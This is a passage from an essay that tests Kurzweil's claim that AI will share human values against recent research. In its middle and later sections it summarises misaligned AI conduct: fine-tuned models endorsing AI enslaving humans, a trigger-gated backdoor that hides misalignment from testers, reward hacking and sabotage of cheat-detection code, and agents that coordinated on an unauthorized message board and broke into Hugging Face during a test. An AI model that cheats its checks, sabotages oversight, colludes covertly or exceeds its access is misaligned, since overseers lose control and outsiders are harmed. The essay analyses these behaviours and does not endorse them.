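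It works partly because the machine adds no ideas of its own. Wrong guesses about important words are already a safety worry with speech implants, as 江流川 notes. Once the software could complete a user's plans and not only her sentences, she would find it much harder to tell its wrong guesses from her own changes of mind.

Musk told Urban in 2017 that people without disabilities might be using such devices in eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients. The eight years have passed, and the ten will be up in 2027. Meanwhile, AI running in data centers now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI system, Claude, without an implant to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), which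 maintain software that checks proofs, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

### Machines that learned from human writing

Kurzweil expected machines to become like us because engineers would copy the brain. Today's leading AI systems were developed differently, but they fit his argument almost as well. They start out as language models, programs that learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of which people wrote. Their makers then train them further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The resulting systems can comfort someone or argue about ethics in ordinary English. Thomas Ray expected digital intelligence to be fundamentally alien, and he was wrong, at least on the surface.

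There is good evidence that this training gives models much of human morality. Dillion and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, asked GPT-3.5 to rate how right or wrong the behavior was in 464 short scenarios. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with Americans' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Dillion and colleagues (2025) then asked people to rate advice on fifty dilemmas from a newspaper's ethics column. They rated the advice from a newer model, GPT-4o, as slightly more moral and trustworthy than the columnist's.

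Such results would have been hard to imagine in 2005, when Yudkowsky and others worried that nobody could write down what people care about. The models learned it from the text, including the exceptions and the hard cases, without anyone having to specify it.

*Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023) compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 65 countries. The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled its people's, with a correlation of −0.70. This fits Hibbard's expectation that AI would reflect the wealthy and powerful first, though the cause was probably only that they had written more of the training text.

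Knowing what people think is right is also different from acting on it. A con artist may understand kindness very well.

Betley and colleagues (2025) accidentally found a way to separate the two, which they describe in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o a little more on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. Nothing in the examples was about ethics or AI. Then they asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming.

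The researchers picked eight questions that brought out what they called misaligned answers, and the model gave such answers about 20 percent of the time. It declared that AI should enslave humans, for example, or offered a bored user dangerous advice. The rate in normal use would be lower because the questions were chosen to bring the behavior out. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to the same questions. Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder, gave them only about 5 percent of the time.

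In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone didn't cause the misalignment. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would slip a flaw into a stranger's program, and then to have played that character everywhere. In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. That model was misaligned only when the marker was there, so anyone who tested it without the marker would have thought it was fine.

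Other groups soon found the same effect with more ordinary training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in very small models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside a model that grew stronger as the model became misaligned. Turning this pattern up or down made the model behave worse or better. In the original training text, the pattern was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters.

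This fits Kurzweil's premise uncomfortably well, because the model learned both the villain and the helpful assistant from what people have written. It learned many other characters the same way, and a few thousand examples were enough to change which one it played. The same OpenAI team found that a few hundred good examples would usually change it back. That is encouraging, but it also means that whoever does the last round of training has a lot of power over what the model is like.

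In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested something closer to normal practice than training on sabotaged code. Companies train models on programming tasks that a program scores automatically, and a model can sometimes cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The researchers gave a model information about such cheats and trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training process where the cheats were possible. When it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other ways, which they hadn't trained it to do. Asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

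The researchers reduced the wider misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, though it went on cheating. Apparently a model learns that it is a cheat only when its cheating breaks the rules.

Even writing about AI affects how AI models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) added invented documents to a model's original training text. Documents about AIs behaving badly made the model behave worse, while those about AIs behaving well cut its rate of misaligned choices from 45 percent to 9 percent. Kurzweil's advice, which he himself called vague, was to spread good values through society, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs is a fairly literal way to do that.

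### 1,200 agents and a message board

Researchers ran all these experiments in laboratories, on models they had deliberately altered. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

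OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 joined in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

Many students would recognize the motive, so in a way these machines were like us. A commercial company built them in an open market and trained them largely on human writing, as the origin and market selection steps of Kurzweil's argument require. They also organized hundreds of participants around an aim that no person had given them, and harmed somebody who had nothing to do with the test. It is one incident, and the investigators didn't find agents that wanted to hurt people. But Kurzweil's argument was meant to give people reason to expect fewer incidents like this.

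He could reply that these agents weren't in anybody's brain, so the merger hadn't protected anyone from them yet. That has been true of every powerful AI so far.

### An economy that doesn't need people

Kurzweil also argued that AI will be ours because it will be deeply integrated into society's infrastructure. That integration has largely happened without implants, since companies and governments now use AI throughout their work. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the integration itself could be the danger, even if no AI ever rebels.

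They start from the premise that economies and states serve people because they depend on them, not out of kindness. Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a government that treats them badly enough will find it hard to function. Voting and the law help too, but this dependence has always backed them up.

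AI could gradually remove the dependence. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and better AI is acting sensibly, and a competitor that refuses may go out of business. As wages shrink, consumers matter less to companies. A state that collects most of its taxes from AI firms has less need to keep its citizens content. The paper compares this with oil-rich countries, whose governments can often ignore the public because their revenue comes from oil. Culture may also come to depend less on people once machines produce most of it and people spend much of their time with AI companions.

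Each change makes the others harder to resist. People with less money have less influence over politics, and a government that listens to them less is less likely to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues think this process, a value drift across a whole civilization, could leave people unable to affect their own future at all, though nobody had chosen this.

If they are right, Kurzweil's premise that AI will belong to our civilization is true, but it doesn't follow that AI will reflect our values. Our civilization reflects our values partly because it needs us, and the AI he expects would remove that need.

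When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that he doubted this would happen if engineers could make each AI do what its designers intend at little extra cost. He reasoned that people with loyal and very capable AI advisers could ask where a policy was leading and get an honest answer. Owners of capital wouldn't knowingly lose control of their companies, and voters could act before it was too late. Greenblatt worries more that a small group would use loyal AIs to seize power on purpose.

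His reply has force, because the paper does rely on people failing to notice or act together over a long period. But the reply assumes that alignment succeeds, and the experiments with GPT-4o are a reason not to count on that. It may also assume that people will have AI advisers working for them. Even an honest adviser might tell a worker that she is going to lose her job and can do nothing about it.

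Kulveit (2025) answered critics in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, complaining that people tend to solve the problem in one area by assuming that another still works. For example, someone worried about wages expects the government to redistribute money, without asking why it would still want to. Kurzweil's answer to job losses is open to this complaint. He told the *Guardian* that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would begin in the 2030s and soften the loss of jobs. He may be right, but people would then live on an income they had no economic power to defend.

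The merger may not keep people employable, because the economy would need merged people for what their machine part could do. Kurzweil forecasts that the biological part of a merged mind will contribute almost nothing by the 2040s, and employers could use the machine part without the person.
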